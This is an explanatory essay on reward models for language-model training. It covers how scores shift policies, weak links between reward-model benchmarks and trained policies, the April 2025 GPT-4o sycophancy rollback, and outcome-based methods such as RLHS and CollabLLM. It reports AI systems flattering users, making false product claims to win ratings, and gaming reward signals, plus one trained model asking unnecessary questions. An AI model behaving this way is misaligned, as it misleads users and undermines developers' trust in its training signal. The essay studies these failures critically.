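*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2024) uses ordinary preference data to train a reward model that writes an improved response instead of returning a score, then uses that text to give the policy feedback on particular tokens. Policies trained this way refused fewer harmless requests and had less bias toward long summaries. The improved responses can show which words to change, but the reward model learns to write them from the same preference data, so they contain no new information about the asker.

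*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) removes the reward model. The policy trains on responses paired with written comments, and learns to produce the kind of response that would receive a given comment. To get a good answer, the developer gives the policy a favourable comment in advance. Someone still has to decide which comments count as favourable, and that depends on how the answer will be used. "Accurate but very short" is praise for an answer that goes into a form but a complaint about an essay. A comment such as "too technical for a patient" can preserve context that a score would lose, but only if its writer knew who was asking.

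## What happens when a model is trained on scores that ignore how its answers are used?

Odd scores do harm only if they affect the trained policy. Many of the strangest scores in the one-word experiment went to replies that a chatbot would rarely give, such as fragments of code. Whether such scores affect training depends mostly on how likely the policy already was to give those replies.

### From scores to probabilities

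The effect of a score on the policy follows from the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score).

The new probabilities are these products, rescaled to add up to 1. (The earlier formulas used β for the strength of the penalty. Here β is 1 divided by that strength, so a larger β lets the scores change the policy more.)

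For example, a prompt might have two likely answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If β = 1 and the second answer scores 1 point higher, its product is 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, against 0.6 for the first. After rescaling, the first answer has a probability of about 36% and the second about 64%, so a modest gap in score has reversed which answer users usually see.

At β = 1, if an answer that the policy gives once in a million times scores 4 points above everything else, its probability rises about 55-fold, since exp(4) is 54.6. The policy still gives it only about once in 18,000 times. It would need an advantage of almost 14 points to become as likely as all the other answers together. Small score gaps between likely answers therefore affect the policy's output much more than extreme scores for answers it rarely gives.

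The first half of that conclusion depends on β. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a penalty strength of 0.05, which makes β 20. On the same score scale, an advantage of 0.7 would be enough for the one-in-a-million answer to overtake all the others.

In practice, training usually stops well before it reaches this optimum, and rare answers barely move in the time available. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out how fast each answer moves. In their simplest case, where the answers have no features in common, the push on an answer at any moment is

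probability × (score − average score).

For the 40% answer above, this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the one-in-a-million answer, it is about 0.000004, which is 60,000 times smaller. They prove, for simplified policies with one prompt, that wrong scores on sufficiently rare answers leave the policy almost unchanged. With longer training, the answers must be much rarer for this to hold. In a real network, related answers also share features, so training on a common answer can change the probability of a rare one.

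The low scores for names of groups are therefore harder to dismiss than the low scores for code. A chatbot rarely replies with such a name alone, but it often chooses between a history answer that names the people affected and a vaguer one. Suppose the two answers are equally likely before training and including the name lowers the score by half a point, as it might if the penalty carries over to full sentences. Training then raises the probability of the vaguer answer from 50% to 62% at β = 1 and to nearly 100% at β = 20.

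When an underspecified preference splits judges evenly between two answers, the answers get equal scores. The formula also shows that the policy then keeps favouring whichever answer the starting model favoured.

Some wrong scores even help training. Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a score of 1, a mediocre but more likely answer 0.8, and the rest −1. The policy moved toward the mediocre answer and got stuck there. When they wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one. A policy could get stuck in the same way on a generic answer that suits most readers fairly well but none very well, though the experiment did not involve different readers.

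### Do tests of reward models predict the trained policy?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test items on which the best response gets the highest score. Accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

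Benchmark scores were a less reliable guide to the results of training. The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same starting model with 17 of the reward models. Low scores did identify the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models differed from the policy in their base model or in the kinds of prompts used to train them.

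Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, however well it ranks them. At β = 1, for example, a score gap of 0.01 between two equally likely answers shifts their split only to 50.25% and 49.75%.

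To test this, the team squeezed together the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order. The policy improved more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones that had wider gaps between scores. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model in the sample. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when a policy has time to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

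Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that should not affect training. Across 13 reward models and four starting policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Tests of how well reward models suit individual users are also weak predictors. *Personalized RewardBench* had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, and two alternatives had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14. Huo and colleagues, however, report a strong correlation between their test of six separate qualities and results after PPO.

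*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than 1 point on each of three benchmarks, and used each to train a copy of Qwen3 8B. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but on outside tests one kept improving while the other collapsed.

The team traced the difference to the reasons the reward models gave for their judgements. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies but cites its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge can learn to add bullet points without being kind. On one benchmark, the reward model that ruined its policy gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model.

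Accuracy correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.38, with the quality of the trained policies. When the team counted a choice as correct only if the reason was sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. Those figures come from a small set of judges, several of them the team's own, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them. But *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that higher benchmark scores did not always lead to better policies. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed its policy toward longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one did not.

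### The GPT-4o update

Most of these experiments evaluate a policy using benchmarks or another model's scores, which don't measure whether people benefited from following its answers. The best-known case where approval didn't match benefit is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

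In the short post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It explained more fully on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, each with its own weight, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

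A small change in how signals are weighted may reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid reply scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. With 20% of the weight on thumbs-up, the candid reply wins by 1.6 to 1.4. With 30%, the flattering reply wins by 1.6 to 1.4, although the scores on each signal are the same.

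A thumbs-up records how a reply seemed when the user read it. If someone asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant and the chatbot praises their courage, they may rate the reply within seconds, though the restaurant could take a year to fail. Unlike a labeler rating a stranger's conversation, users who rate their own conversations know who is asking and why. But they don't know what will follow from the advice, and the reply itself influences what they expect. Adding the user's situation to the prompt would not, on its own, make the rating reflect how the advice turned out.

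OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and tracked their thumbs ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

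The case is good evidence that a developer can train on approval from real users, get good results in tests of approval, and still have to withdraw the model within days. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and did not publish an experiment that separated them. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It gave no weights and no measure of what happened to users who followed the advice.

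OpenAI also did not describe the primary signal, so the case does not show that a scalar reward model caused the sycophancy. If the primary signal did come from such a model, that model had been limiting the sycophancy.

### Feedback after the consequences

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) asks for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried it on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. Training has four steps:

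1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. The language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The simulated customer, who now knows the outcome, compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. The chatbot trains on 10,000 of these choices, either through a reward model and PPO or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

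For comparison, the team trained other chatbots on choices that the simulated customer made before learning the outcome, as in ordinary RLHF. They then scored customers' actual outcomes. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scored −1. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

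A chatbot built on Llama 2 7B and trained with PPO on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised average utility to 0.18.

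The team then had 200 people shop with chatbots built on Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary RLHF would collect only the ratings in the first row, where the two chatbots are almost equal. The participants acted out needs the researchers had assigned them and chose from a few set questions with prepared replies, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real shopping.

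Liang and colleagues explain the result with two averages. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on the purchase's average value across everything the customer thinks might be true, and the chatbot can change what the customer thinks. In the hindsight version, the facts come from a simulation that does not include the chatbot's claims.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A false claim that raises the customer's confidence that it has 8K from 20% to 90% raises the value they expect from −0.6 to 0.8. The simulated television still lacks 8K, so a score given after the outcome does not reward the chatbot for the false claim.

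### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Some consequences appear within the conversation. If a chatbot guesses wrongly what someone wants, that person has to correct it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by how the conversation goes afterwards.

To score a reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the chatbot cannot see, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the average, over possible continuations, of

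task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

Length is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The result is still a single number, but it now depends on what the simulated user wanted.

In one conversation, a user asked for code to split a text file into tokens. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the code at once and wrongly assumed that the user wanted common words removed. The trained model first asked what the user needed. A language model judging helpfulness scored the immediate code higher, but when Wu and colleagues looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher because it led to code that worked. This suggests that scoring responses by what follows them could help correct the pattern in WildBench, where responses that asked for clarification usually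 lost.

The table compares the original model with the same model told to ask questions and with a version trained on the new scores using DPO. The document score measures overlap with the text the user had in mind. The other two columns give the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
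| Trained on later turns | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The gains were consistent but modest, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and mathematics tasks. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot's help, the training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant in the writing study complained that the chatbot had asked for information they had already given.

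### Problems with scoring by outcomes

Both methods rely on simulated people, who may behave differently from real ones. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter one. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But this setting was easy to simulate, because whether a purchase was good depended on its price and one feature. Predicting what happens to someone who leaves a job or confronts a relative is much harder.

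Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation give the chatbot no reason to deceive, because its claims can't change the simulated facts. They are right that it can't change those facts, but it can still earn high scores by steering customers toward whatever the simulation overrates. If the simulation wrongly treats extended warranties as good value, for example, the chatbot will score well by talking customers into buying them.

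In CollabLLM, the simulated user and the judge of engagement both respond to the chatbot's own words, so the argument is weaker here. The formula also gives up to one point for engagement, as much as for complete success at a task scored from 0 to 1. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by being pleasant to talk to, which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

Using real outcomes would avoid simulation errors, but they can take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues calculate how much error can come from looking only a limited number of steps ahead. If each step after a conversation is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the step before, stopping after 10 steps can misjudge the difference between two outcomes by up to 3.1, when the largest possible difference is 10. After 50 steps, the maximum error is about 0.05.

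It is also hard to tell which reply caused an outcome. A shop could use returns to judge its chatbot's replies, but some people return televisions because they are too big for the room, and others keep bad ones because returning them is a nuisance. The effects of advice may be small, too. If better advice raises the share of people who succeed from 50% to 52%, a standard test needs roughly 10,000 people in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. A large company could compare two versions of a chatbot this way, but it could hardly test each reply.

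The choice of outcome matters too, because a chatbot can sometimes improve an outcome by changing what the person wants. In the shopping experiment, the need for 8K resolution was fixed, but a real chatbot might persuade the customer that 8K is pointless and sell them something else. The customer might be happy months later, and the advice might even have been good, but a late satisfaction rating can't show whether the advice was good or only persuasive.

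The same problem affects OpenAI's plan, after the GPT-4o update, to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time. One safeguard is to record what people want before the conversation begins and judge the outcome against that, as both experiments did with their simulated users. But real users often don't state their goals, and some change their minds for good reasons.
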